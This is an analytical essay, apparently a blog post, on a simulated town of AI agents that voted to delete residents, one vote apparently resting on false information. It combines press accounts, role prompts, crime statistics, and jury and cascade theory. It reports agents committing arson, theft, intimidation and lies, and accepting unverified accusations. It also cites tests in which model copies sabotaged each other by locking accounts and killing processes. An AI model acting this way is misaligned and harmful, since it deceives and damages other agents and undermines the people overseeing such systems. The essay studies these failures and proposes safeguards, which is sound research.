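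Press accounts disagree on how the vote came about. According to ThePrint, which relays the Guardian, the pair's behavior worried other agents so much that they drafted an "agent removal act", without which the deletion would have been impossible. About 70% of the agents then voted for it. A reposted article, *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh\*t*, cites Channel 4 News and attributes the vote to a rule that Mira had hallucinated. Shaastra reports that an agent voted to delete itself when faced with the consequences of its actions.

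If the other agents drafted the law, it wasn't a hallucination, so at least one account must be wrong or incomplete. The Guardian's version also doesn't explain why the agents would need a law, since the platform allowed removal by vote from the beginning. Perhaps they didn't know this. If Mira acted on an invented rule, the case is the first season's nearest parallel to the September vote, because a false belief led to a deletion. If the others passed a law and applied it, they imposed a harsh penalty on a known offender.

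Mira had actually committed offenses, with 25 acts of arson and 11 thefts listed in the paper's breakdown for the mixed world. The victims and bystanders of a theft learn who did it, so many voters would have had firsthand reasons to want Mira gone, whereas the agents in September relied on false information.

The phrase "voted to delete itself" also leaves out most of the voters. The episode became famous because Mira, the target, consented, but Mira's vote could be decisive only if enough others had already agreed (six in a town of ten).

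### Normative drift

Emergence AI's broadest claim from the first season is that agents change their conduct under the influence of the agents around them, which it calls normative drift. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, presents it as evidence that the safety of a model may depend on the company it keeps. The paper measures drift by comparing how often each model's agents broke the rules in a world of their own and in the mixed world:

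| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The Claude result attracted the most attention but rests on the least evidence, three violations in 8,168 actions, all by Kade on the tenth day. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, then committed no more violations. Lovely, the other agent running on Claude, committed none, although the company's post attributes intimidation and theft to Claude-based agents in general.

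Chance could account for some of the difference. Kade committed 3 violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. At that rate, its 1,826 actions in the Claude world would have produced 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time (treating actions as independent, which they aren't quite). The other nine Claude agents also had clean records, which makes pure chance less likely. But nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so the comparison can't show whether Kade absorbed its neighbors' norms in the mixed world or would have retaliated for such an attack in either world.

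The Grok result is much larger. At their usual rate, the Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in the mixed world, but they committed ten. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a better-behaved majority restrained them. Another explanation is that violence in the Grok world provoked more violence. Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor hit back at once, and within 90 minutes there were threats and a theft. In the mixed world, the three Grok agents lived among seven others and may just have had fewer neighbors who retaliated. Their surroundings would still have affected their behavior, but the agents wouldn't have needed to learn any norm.

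The Claude agents told 18 verified lies in their own world, but the two in the mixed world told none, even though they lived among thieves and arsonists. If bad company had made those two worse in general, one would expect them to have lied more. Their clean record proves little, though, because the 18 lies came from only about six episodes among ten agents, and two agents would have been involved in few of them anyway.

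The paper also presents the shape of the mixed world's crime curve, a steep rise and then a plateau, as a sign of drift. The agents' deaths are a simpler explanation for the plateau. Both the company's post and Desmarais mention that crime leveled off when seven of the ten agents had died. Flora and Mira had committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown by agent, so losing even one of them would have flattened the curve without any change in the agents' norms. The totals are also uncertain, because the company's post reports 352 crimes in that world, and the paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

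Akkil told Shaastra that hugs and crimes both spread, and that an agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour. The magazine gives no figures, and agents who gather in one place have more chances to hug each other whether or not they copy anyone. The paper presents its observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal, not as causal claims about the models. That caution applies especially to the mixed world, because its published figures cover a single run with only two Claude agents, one of which never broke a rule.

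## How the agents' instructions may have shaped the vote

Each agent in the first season started with a long set of instructions about who it was and how to live in the town. Akkil and colleagues published this prompt, along with the ten role descriptions and the town's original constitution. Nitta said in July that the characters and roles carried over to the second season, so these texts are the best available guide to what the agents who voted in September had read. But the wording may have changed between seasons, and the press reports quote none of it.

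The texts support the objection that the company may only have watched agents follow its instructions. It cast one agent as a spy and another as a troublemaker, put them in a town that could vote to delete its residents, and then reported intrigue. The blogger reamby made a similar argument in *The World that deleted itself* about the first season, whose results also reflect a context that particular people designed.

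### Roles that invite intrigue

Several role descriptions called for manipulation or conflict. Emergence AI instructed Mira, the behavior analyst, to run trust tests, "spread strategic information" and learn to predict the other agents well enough to engineer outcomes. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was supposed to trade, expose or "weaponize" what it learned. Anchor had the title of conflict mediator, but its job was to "manufacture productive conflict". Flora, the resource strategist, was supposed to lobby agents in person before votes and use its credits to win loyalty or destabilize rivals.

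The prompt shared by all agents also has a section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", which warns that agents lose energy and influence faster through empty talk and passive observation. An accepted proposal replenishes Influence, one of an agent's four needs, so an agent that gets a removal through the Town Hall benefits whether or not the accusation was true. Article 2 of the constitution makes voting a duty and treats silence as a violation. An agent with doubts could still vote no, but abstaining for lack of information would break the rules.

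Some of the prompt's wording is openly theatrical. The description of the arson tool reserves it for cases where "your character" is driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. Elsewhere, the prompt addresses the model as an AI agent living among other agents, so a model could reasonably conclude either that it was playing a character or that it was acting as itself.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials of classic psychological effects on AI agents. A one-sentence persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect. This supports the objection in general, but it also means that nobody can tell from a role's wording alone how it will change an agent's behavior.

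The objection explains why an agent would make a false claim better than it explains why the others believed it. An agent in Mira's or Blackbox's role might well start a rumor, although strategic information doesn't have to be false. But no agent's role includes believing what it hears. Blackbox's role even includes looking for contradictions between what agents say and do, which is close to fact-checking. The published prompt also doesn't mention that the town can vote to delete a resident, so at least in the first season, agents had to get that idea from somewhere else.

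The instructions may have lacked a rule against lying that the company intended to include. Akkil and colleagues write that every agent was prohibited from deception, theft, violence and arson. But the prompt, the five constitutional articles and the three tool descriptions that they reproduce prohibit only theft, violence and arson. If those texts are complete, the agents were not told that lying was prohibited.

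### Instructions that call for care

Other passages should have made a careless vote less likely. The prompt includes instructions to approach proposals with "a critical mind", weigh the pros and cons, and not vote for everything, and it ends with an instruction not to simply follow others. Article 2, which makes voting compulsory, also requires independent judgment. An agent that accepted an accusation and went along with the majority neglected some of its instructions, even if it obeyed other ones.

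These passages may have little effect. At every turn, the first season's Claude agents read the advice against voting for everything, and they still cast 98% of their votes in favor.

The constitution also requires evidence for some claims, but it does not expressly require it for accusations. Article 3 denies recognition to any claim of "evolution", "discovery" or "progress" without a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration. Article 5 disqualifies grant pitches that lack linked evidence. An agent could therefore call another agent a thief and seek its deletion without linking to any evidence.

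A conscientious voter might extend the principle to accusations by analogy, and the town could amend the article to say so. But Article 3 could also help an accuser, because it calls stagnation a breach of the social contract. An accuser could easily claim that an agent contributes nothing, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

### What it costs to check a claim

Suppose a voter at the Town Hall hears that a neighbor has been stealing. Reading the proposal or searching the archive takes one tool call, and the paper's tool catalog lists no location requirement for either. Messaging the accused or a witness also takes one call, but the voter has to wait for a reply. To see a witness's stored memory, the voter has to find the witness, walk over, make the request and walk back to vote. Agents make these calls one at a time while their energy falls.

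The checks that take more effort are also less conclusive, since a witness can be wrong or lie. The credit ledger would settle the matter, but agents apparently can't search it.

A simple calculation shows when checking pays for an agent that would otherwise vote for the removal. Let *q* be the chance that the accusation is false, *s* the chance that a check would reveal this, *v* the chance that the voter's change of mind would save the target, and *L* the voter's loss if the town deletes an innocent neighbor. Checking is worth its cost *c* if

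*q* × *s* × *v* × *L* > *c*.

In an invented example, the accusation has a 20% chance of being false, the voter's change of mind would save the target one time in four, and a wrongful deletion would be as bad for the voter as losing ten credits. Checking a conclusive record is worth 0.2 × 1 × 0.25 × 10, or half a credit. Asking a witness who could settle the question 30% of the time is worth 0.15 credits. If each check takes time and energy worth 0.2 credits, the voter should consult the record but not the witness. A voter that benefits from having one fewer competitor may have no reason to check at all. But an agent that finds proof can announce it to the whole town, which considerably raises *v*, the chance of saving the target.

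Language models may not reason this way, but some adjust how much they check based on experience. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested this in a cooperative escape game with four agents, one of them scripted. Checking a teammate's puzzle cost a coin, and an agent that volunteered a wrong password died. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks than they did without memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks per game with memory and 4.9 without.

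By the same logic, agents in the town may have stopped checking a neighbor that had been right for days. That habit would usually be sensible, but it would leave them exposed to the neighbor's first false claim.

Chen also found that too much checking can be harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost six times per game, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. That result doesn't apply to a removal vote, because Chen's game eliminated a random agent whenever nobody volunteered a password. In the town, postponing a removal normally kills nobody. If the target is stealing or burning buildings, delay lets the harm continue, but the town can still delete the agent the next day, whereas it can't undo a wrongful deletion.

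### Agents that didn't check and agents that couldn't

华尔街见闻 reports that agents accepted false information without checking it. This could mean that the voters ignored a record they could have checked, but it may also be that no record existed that could settle the claim.

Agents often check claims when checking is easy. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave teams of three agents a shared code repository and a message board, and observed 42 teams without feeding them any claims about other agents' conduct. When one agent posted a diagnosis that pointed to a particular line of code, the others typically opened the relevant file or test before endorsing it or changing course. Zhang describes this as the dominant pattern but doesn't report how often agents skipped the check, and the teammates had no obvious reason to lie. Still, the finding makes it seem less likely that failing to check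 is a fixed trait of language models. If the September voters ignored a record that was just as easy to open, the explanation is more likely to be something about the town, such as the effort of checking, the pressure to act or hostility toward the target.

Agents without access to the facts can sometimes compare reports. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a listener had to choose routes using only the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. As the lying increased, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Comparing reports works only if the sources are independent, and a town where everyone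 has heard the same rumor may have no second independent source.

Even if the September voters had no way to check the information, they could still have voted no. Being unable to check it would excuse them for not knowing it was false, but it wouldn't explain why they treated an unverifiable claim as enough to delete an agent.

### How far identical prompts answer the objection

Emergence AI can answer the role-play objection by pointing out that the five first-season worlds had identical instructions but turned out very differently. The instructions alone can't explain why one character, Kade, whose role is to take risks that others avoid, broke no rules in the Claude world but committed 3.6 violations per 100 actions in the Grok world.

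The roles could still have been a necessary part of the cause, because a role that calls for manufactured conflict might be harmless with one model and dangerous with another. The company would have to change the roles to measure their effect, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet varied the mix.

Three agents in the mixed world ran on the same Gemini model with different roles, which offers a little evidence of how roles affect conduct. Flora committed 7.8 violations per 100 actions, Mira 3.1 and Anchor 0.6. Anchor had by far the lowest rate, although its role is the only one of the three that explicitly recommends physical confrontation. The gap could still reflect their roles, but chance encounters in a single run could also explain much of it, so these figures suggest only that a role's wording poorly predicts an agent's conduct.

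In another experiment, Anthropic varied the roles in groups of agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive "did not make much difference", and all the versions produced bad games. That result may not tell us much about rumors and votes. Anthropic's test of incompatible goals is closer to the town's conditions. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Nobody had given them hostile roles, but they soon sabotaged one another by locking accounts and killing competing processes. The outcome depended heavily on the model. 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

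Clashing ordinary goals are therefore enough to cause serious conflict, even without theatrical roles. This weakens the claim that the agents were merely acting, but the instructions could still be responsible, because people had assigned the clashing goals too. The town's agents likewise compete for credits they need to stay alive.

The company's explanation in Live Science was that the agents had time to develop distinct traits. Without a controlled comparison, that is hard to separate from the effect of the instructions. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of agents running continuously in an open environment, found that activity the agents started themselves rose steeply after the researchers removed instructions against autonomy. The researchers had also made other changes during the run, including giving the agents a daily income, and concluded that they couldn't cleanly separate emergence from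 the new instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) raises a similar problem about Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where striking posts could come from the agents or from people prompting them. Comparing Emergence World's two seasons wouldn't isolate the effect of the instructions either, because the company changed the models, the economy and the shock events together.

The roles probably made false claims more likely, and the duty to vote may have made hasty decisions more likely. Neither explains why enough agents believed the claim. Even if role-play was the main cause, the result would still be somewhat relevant in practice, because businesses also give agents roles and tell them to act without waiting. In that case, though, the first remedy to try would be a better prompt.

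### Rules in a prompt and conditions in software

Akkil and colleagues doubt that a better prompt would be enough. They distinguish between a rule written in a prompt, which works only as long as the model follows it, and a condition enforced by software. The instruction to "use independent judgment" is a prompt rule, whereas the Town Hall's location requirement is enforced by software and holds whatever the agent believes or argues.

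In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written prohibition with automatic penalties in a simulated market where two AI-run firms could collude by dividing up the products. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 and ran each setup 90 times. Firms with no rule against collusion averaged 3.10. A prohibition in the prompt lowered the average only to 3.02, while automatic warnings, fines and suspensions lowered it to 1.82. These penalties changed the firms' incentives without blocking their decisions, so the experiment is evidence for enforcement in general rather than for hard conditions.

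The rule for suspending firms from the market is closer to a removal vote. The software would suspend a firm only after a required number of suspicious rounds in a row. It rejected 244 suspension requests because the streak was too short and granted 12. An evidence requirement can evidently prevent many premature exclusions, at least when the evidence consists of numbers the software can calculate itself.

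A similar condition could prevent a removal vote from opening without linked evidence. The proposer would name the offense and link to an entry in the credit ledger or action log. The software would check that the entry exists and that it records the target committing that offense. The vote would open only if both checks passed, and every voter would then see the entry beside the proposal, which would save them most of the work of checking the accusation.

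Article 5 accepts a blog post as evidence for a grant pitch. If the same standard applied to accusations, an accuser could publish its accusation as a blog post and then link to it. *PCM* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing messages between agents that carry their own proof. A digital signature isn't enough, because it shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. In *PCM*, a separate service that the agent can't control signs the results of the agent's tool calls, and the agent's own report of success doesn't count as proof. The equivalent in the town would be to accept only records that agents can't write.

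The condition would also have to be in the code that deletes an agent. If it were only in the instructions of the Town Hall Administrator, which is itself a language model, it would be another rule in a prompt. Successful proposals can change critical simulation settings, so the designers would also have to make sure that a vote couldn't change the condition.

Even a well-built condition would protect an agent that really was plotting in whispers, because no eligible record would show the plot. It also wouldn't require the evidence to be relevant, so a group that wanted to get rid of a neighbor could cite a real but trivial theft from the first week. Whether it would have stopped the September vote depends on what the false information was about, and the press reports don't include that detail.

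### Runs that would separate the causes

In the company's May post, Akkil and colleagues list role structures and verification requirements among the features that the platform can vary. Four changes would be especially useful, each compared with an unchanged baseline in which agents hear the same false accusation:

| Run | What changes | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral roles | Plain job descriptions replace the ten role texts | Fewer removals would implicate the roles |
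| Free checking | Agents can search the ledger and action log at no cost | More checks and fewer removals would implicate the cost of checking |
| True accusation | The target really committed the offense | An equal number of removals would suggest that truth made no difference |
| No removal option | The Town Hall can't delete agents | Hostility by other means would show that the problem goes beyond the voting rule |

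The run with a true accusation is probably the most informative. If agents remove the target in 90% of runs after a true accusation and 20% after a false one, they are fairly good at telling the two apart. If the rates are 90% and 88%, they are approving removal after almost any accusation. The accusation should have the same wording in both cases, so that only the records differ.

The neutral-role run would still have the duty to vote and the bias toward action in its shared prompt, so a further version should remove those too. If the experimenters plant the accusation, the run tests only how agents respond to a false claim. To find out whether the roles make agents invent false claims, the experimenters would have to plant none and count those that appear.

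The company could make checking free by giving agents a free search tool or by putting the relevant record in their prompts, and it should try both. If agents ignore the tool but change their votes when the record is in their prompts, cost wasn't the obstacle, and the software should show the evidence automatically. If they vote for the removal even with the contradicting record in their prompts, better access won't help. In the run without a removal option, the company could use diaries and relationship labels to check whether agents still believed the accusation, and the logs to check whether they robbed or threatened the target instead.

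To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 60% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 42 runs per condition, or 210 for the baseline and four variations. Full 16-day runs would be far too expensive. One-day runs started from a saved copy of the town would take 210 days of simulation, less than twice the total for all the second season's worlds.

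## Why a large majority can agree on something false

Removing an agent from a full town requires seven of ten votes. A high threshold like this protects well against mistakes that voters make separately, but much less well against a mistake they share. The theory behind this difference comes from work on juries, elections and fashions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet. It appeared in a 1785 essay that Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, call a pioneering use of probability to understand social issues. Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The theorem has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) labels competence and independence:

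- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than ½.
- **Independence:** learning that one voter is right or wrong doesn't change the probability that another is.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time in a group of three and 98% of the time in a group of nine, because when mistakes are independent, more than half the voters are rarely wrong at once.

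The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the probability of a correct majority falls toward zero as the group grows (List, 2002, *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*).

### A worked example

Suppose ten agents vote on whether to delete an innocent neighbor. The proposer votes yes and the target votes no, so the removal needs six of the other eight. Let *e* be the probability that each of these eight wrongly votes yes. If they err independently, the probability that exactly *k* out of *n* voters do so is given by the binomial formula,

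C(*n*, *k*) × *e*ᵏ × (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. The removal passes with six, seven or eight yes votes from the eight, so its probability is

28*e*⁶(1 − *e*)² + 8*e*⁷(1 − *e*) + *e*⁸.

The numbers below are invented. In the first row, each agent errs independently. In the other rows, all eight agents hear the same false claim, and each agent that doesn't check it believes it with probability 0.8. Agents that check always learn the truth and vote no.

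| Situation | Chance that each agent votes yes | Chance that the removal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | 0.2 | 0.12% |
| Shared claim, nobody checks | 0.8 | 80% |
| Shared claim, each has a 25% chance of checking | 0.6 | 32% |
| Shared claim, each has a 50% chance of checking | 0.4 | 5% |

The jump from 0.12% to 80% happens both because the agents err more often and because they err together. To isolate the second effect, suppose that a false claim circulates before only one vote in four, and that agents make no mistakes otherwise. Each agent is then wrong in 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of votes, as in the first row. But the town now deletes an innocent neighbor in 0.25 × 80%, or about 20%, of votes, which is roughly 160 times as often as when equally accurate agents err separately.

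Agents that share a source can make correlated errors, meaning that their mistakes are not independent. If you learn that one agent was fooled, you also learn that a false claim is going around, so the chance that the next agent was fooled rises from 20% to 80%.

The 5% in the last row also assumes that each agent decides independently whether to check. Agents running on the same model with similar prompts might all check or all fail to check. If a single random draw decided for the whole group, the removal would pass 40% of the time.

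However, the example assumes that agents keep what they find to themselves. If one agent's check could convince all the others, the removal could pass only if none of the eight checked, and the chance of it passing would drop to about 0.3%.

### Why more voters may not help

Voters who don't influence one another are not necessarily independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they listened to the same witness, and shared concepts or methods can have a similar effect. In the simulated town, agents can read the same newspaper, and in a single-model world they also share whatever blind spots the model has.

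*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. That probability is typically below 1, the limit in Condorcet's jury theorem. More jurors give the group more interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence.

In a town of 100 agents with the same voting rule, voters would almost never delete an innocent agent if each independently had a 20% chance of making a mistake. If each voter instead had an 80% chance of believing a false claim about the agent, they would delete it about 99% of the time. With so many voters, the share who believe the claim stays close to 80%, which is above the threshold.

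If we consider only votes held under the same shared evidence, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent, as the theorem requires. But its competence condition may then fail, because people who judge well in general can be wrong most of the time in cases where a witness seems honest and is lying. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, since the assumptions that make independence plausible tend to make competence implausible.

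A group may still judge at least as well as one of its members. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that, under premises they consider defensible, large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. In the version that the encyclopedia presents, the main premise is that helpful evidence is at least as common as evidence that misleads to the same degree. A single bad vote like the one in September doesn't contradict this result.

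### Counting one witness several times

A shared claim is more persuasive when voters don't realize that it is shared. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbor is a thief, and witnesses are right 80% of the time. One accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, from 1:9 to 4:9. This raises the probability of guilt to 31%, so the neighbor is still probably innocent.

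With several witnesses, the probability depends on how many more accuse the neighbor than defend it. Call this margin *m*, and let *r* be the initial probability of guilt. List extends a formula of Condorcet's to show that the probability of guilt is then

*r* × *p*ᵐ / (*r* × *p*ᵐ + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)ᵐ).

Six independent accusers and no defenders would raise the voter's estimate of the probability of guilt from 10% to 99.8%. But if five of the six are only repeating the first, the estimate should rise to just 31%. A voter that treats all six accusations as independent would be nearly certain of guilt when the evidence still makes innocence more likely.

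Agents in the town have many opportunities to double count evidence by treating repeats of one report as independent confirmation. An agent might hear a rumor from two neighbors and then read it in the newspaper, whose author picked it up from the same conversations. If the agent's memory summaries keep the claim but drop its origin, nothing in the prompt will show that all three reports share a source.

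The remedy is to count sources instead of speakers. A voter can ask each accuser how it knows, and an accuser that answers "Flora told me" adds no evidence beyond Flora's own claim. This takes more effort than counting accusers, and it fails if agents no longer remember who told them.

Even the existence of an accusation is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. Suppose an innocent agent has nine neighbors, each with an independent 20% chance of mistaking it for a thief, and any neighbor that makes the mistake proposes its removal. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. Voters would then learn very little from an accusation unless they knew what the accuser saw.

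### Information cascades

So far, the voters have lacked good evidence, but a group can also go wrong when most of its members have evidence for the right answer. Two papers from 1992 explain how.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Banerjee describes 100 people choosing in turn between two neighboring restaurants, each able to see the earlier choices. General opinion favors restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the 100 tips favor B, but the person with the one tip for A chooses first. The second person infers that tip from the choice. It cancels out their own, so they follow general opinion and choose A. Since the second person would have chosen A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 choose A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

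An information cascade is a sequence like this, in which people follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, both answers are equally likely at the start, and everyone has a private signal that is right with probability *p*. People see earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and they toss a coin if the evidence is balanced. Applied to a vote on an innocent agent, the sequence might run as follows:

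| Voter | Private signal | Votes already visible | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guilty | None | Remove |
| 2 | Guilty | 1 to remove | Remove |
| 3 | Innocent | 2 to remove | Remove |
| 4 | Innocent | 3 to remove | Remove |
| 5 | Innocent | 4 to remove | Remove |
| 6 | Innocent | 5 to remove | Remove |

Voter 3 can infer that voter 1 had a guilty signal and that voter 2 probably did too, and together these outweigh its own signal. Voter 4 realizes that voter 3 would have voted to remove with either signal, so it learns nothing from that vote and reasons just as voter 3 did. The vote to remove is unanimous even though four of the six signals pointed to innocence.

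Each voter here is acting sensibly, given what it can see. But a voter who joins the cascade stops passing on information, which harms those who vote later. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality. If each voter's signal is right 80% of the time, a long sequence of voters settles into the wrong cascade about 14% of the time, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula. A simple majority of nine independent voters with equally accurate signals would be wrong only 2% of the time.

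Removal votes are prone to this kind of failure because the proposer automatically votes yes, so the first vote is always for removal. If the other voters treat that vote as ordinary evidence of guilt, one more yes is enough to start a cascade. A careful voter would discount the proposer's vote, because the existence of an accuser is weak evidence of guilt.

The order of the other votes matters too. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else does best to follow, so the group relies on one person's information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later voters are better off if the first is slightly less accurate than they are, because the second then uses their own information and the rest learn from both. A town with public reputation scores could easily lose this benefit by letting its most trusted agent speak first.

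### When a cascade breaks

Cascades are fragile because a long one rests on no more evidence than a short one. In the table, the sixth voter sees five votes for removal, but only the first two contain any information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can make the next person consult their own evidence again. A better-informed person late in the sequence can also break the cascade.

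In a calculation with signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade if there is no public information. Adding an average of ten public signals over the whole sequence raises that chance to 98%.

In the town, a ledger entry or an eyewitness could have the same effect if it arrives in time. The theory gives grounds for optimism largely because people can change course. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where 60% of growers had adopted a hybrid corn by 1947, but only 3% were growing it two years later, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. The town can't reverse an agent's deletion.

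Having all agents vote at the same time could stop a cascade from forming, because none could copy another's vote. Banerjee finds that people might agree in advance to keep the first few decision makers from seeing anyone else's choice, so that the group benefits from their separate information.

A cascade can still form in a secret ballot that hides the names but displays a running total, because later voters can follow the margin between yes and no votes without knowing who cast them. To prevent this, the total would have to stay hidden until voting ends. Even then, agents that discussed the case beforehand could have copied one another's opinions before the ballot opened, and hiding the total would not correct a false claim that everybody had already heard.

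The town could also keep its votes public and publish the evidence with them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the earlier signals. In the second case, evidence keeps accumulating even when someone votes against their own signal. If the agents in the table had to state what they personally knew, the fifth voter would count three signals for innocence and two for guilt, and would vote no. Agents would have to report honestly and voters would have to read the reports, but the change is modest because the town hall already lets agents comment on proposals.

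The 1992 models concern choices that people make for themselves, such as where to eat, whereas a vote matters only through its effect on the group's decision, so cascades don't automatically carry over to voting. But *Herding with collective preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) shows that herding can still arise when people care about one another's actions, and it includes sequential elections among the applications.

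In a simultaneous vote, a voter that thinks about how the group will decide can even end up ignoring its own evidence. One agent's vote changes the result only if exactly five of the other seven undecided agents vote yes. An agent that assumes this has five apparent judgments of guilt and two of innocence, so it may vote for removal even if its own evidence favors the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reasoning for a jury of nine, where it leads a juror who believes in guilt to acquit. The encyclopedia also explains that this can't work for everyone, because the reasoning assumes the others are voting on their honest judgments, and they aren't if they reason the same way. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that real voters are this strategic, and it would be surprising if agents in the town were.

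### Believing a claim or going along with the group

In a cascade, a voter comes to believe the target is probably guilty because others seem to think so. An agent can also merely comply, voting for a removal it considers unjustified because it doesn't want to stand out. Either can produce the same seven votes. Better evidence can correct a mistaken belief, but an agent that is only complying already doubts the claim and needs a safer way to say so.

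Agents in the town could have reasons to go along with the majority. Their neighbors decide on grants and gifts, and an agent that defends an unpopular neighbor might worry about being the next target. The original constitution states that "Expression is mandatory; conformity is not", but this doesn't stop agents from punishing a dissenter informally.

A high threshold can also fail because voters go along with the side that is ahead. *Sequential Voting with Externalities*, a paper on public voting such as "likes" on social networks, models people who would rather vote against their favorite than be seen on the losing side. It finds that requiring a larger lead to win doesn't make the result reflect more people's real preferences, because voters start to herd as soon as one side has a small lead. If agents care about their image in this way, raising the threshold for a removal might achieve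 little.

Two changes to the ballot would help separate the explanations. The experimenters could hide who voted which way, and they could also hide the running total:

| Why agents vote yes | Names hidden, total visible | Names and total hidden |
|---|---|---|
| They believe the accusation itself | Little change | Little change |
| They infer guilt from earlier votes | Little change | Fewer yes votes, if their own evidence favors the target |
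| They fear being seen to dissent | Fewer yes votes | Fewer yes votes |

If the only change were to make the ballot secret, a drop in yes votes would be the clearest sign that some agents had gone along with the majority without agreeing. The agents would have to trust that the ballot was secret, though, and in a town of ten they might guess who had dissented.

After a vote, the best way to tell whether an agent believed the accusation or just complied is to compare what it wrote privately with what it did in public. If it doubted the accusation in its diary and then voted yes, that would suggest compliance. If it repeated the accusation as fact, that would suggest belief, especially if it also began to avoid the target or guard its credits. Diaries are imperfect evidence because a language model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its vote, so actions that left the agent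 worse off are stronger evidence.

How agents respond to new evidence is another clue to why they agreed. A cascade should weaken when modest new evidence appears, but Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity based on sanctions or a wish to fit in becomes more robust as more people join. If agents saw a ledger entry that cleared the target and still voted for removal, a cascade would be a poor explanation.

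### Which conditions hold in the town

The first-season paper by Akkil and colleagues makes it possible to compare the models' assumptions with the town's actual rules:

| Model | Condition | In the first-season town |
|---|---|---|
| Jury theorem | The question has a correct answer | Holds for whether an agent stole, but is debatable for whether it deserves deletion |
| Jury theorem | Each voter is more likely right than wrong | Unknown in general, and false whenever a false claim convinces most voters |
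| Jury theorem | Voters err independently | Doesn't hold, since agents talk before voting and share news, and in four worlds all ran on one model |
| Jury theorem | Voters vote for what they believe | Not guaranteed, since agents lobby and offer to trade votes |
| Cascade | Voters decide one after another | Holds |
| Cascade | Later voters know how earlier ones voted | Possible, since agents can tell each other, but the tool list doesn't show whether an open proposal displays its votes |
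| Cascade | Voters have private evidence | Depends on the case: a witness to a theft has some, but an agent that only heard a rumor has none |
| Cascade | Each voter's payoff depends only on its own choice | Doesn't hold, since the vote decides for the whole town |

The voters' lack of independence is the best-documented departure from the conditions that make a majority reliable, and it is enough by itself to make a large majority unreliable. For a cascade, the September voters would also have needed to know how others had voted, and at least some of them would have needed evidence of their own to disregard. The press reports do not cover either point. According to those reports, agents accepted false information from other agents, which fits a shared false claim without further assumptions. If the voters had only the rumor to go on, they had no evidence of their own to disregard, and hiding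 the votes would not have saved the target.

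## Experiments and observed cases of agents copying one another

If the September voters had only a rumor to go on, the outcome depended on how readily agents accept something they haven't seen themselves. The press reports don't settle that. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide what every agent sees and know the right answer in advance, so they can measure how often a group gets it wrong and test what would have prevented the error.

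### The Flag Game

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) built a simple game to study how a group can agree on something false without anyone lying. The program picks one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a random fragment covering one-sixteenth of it. Agents then talk in random pairs. The speaker names a country and gives a one-sentence reason, and the listener adds this to a memory that holds the last eight messages. A red and white fragment of the French flag could equally come from Peru's, so some agents start with evidence that fits the wrong country.

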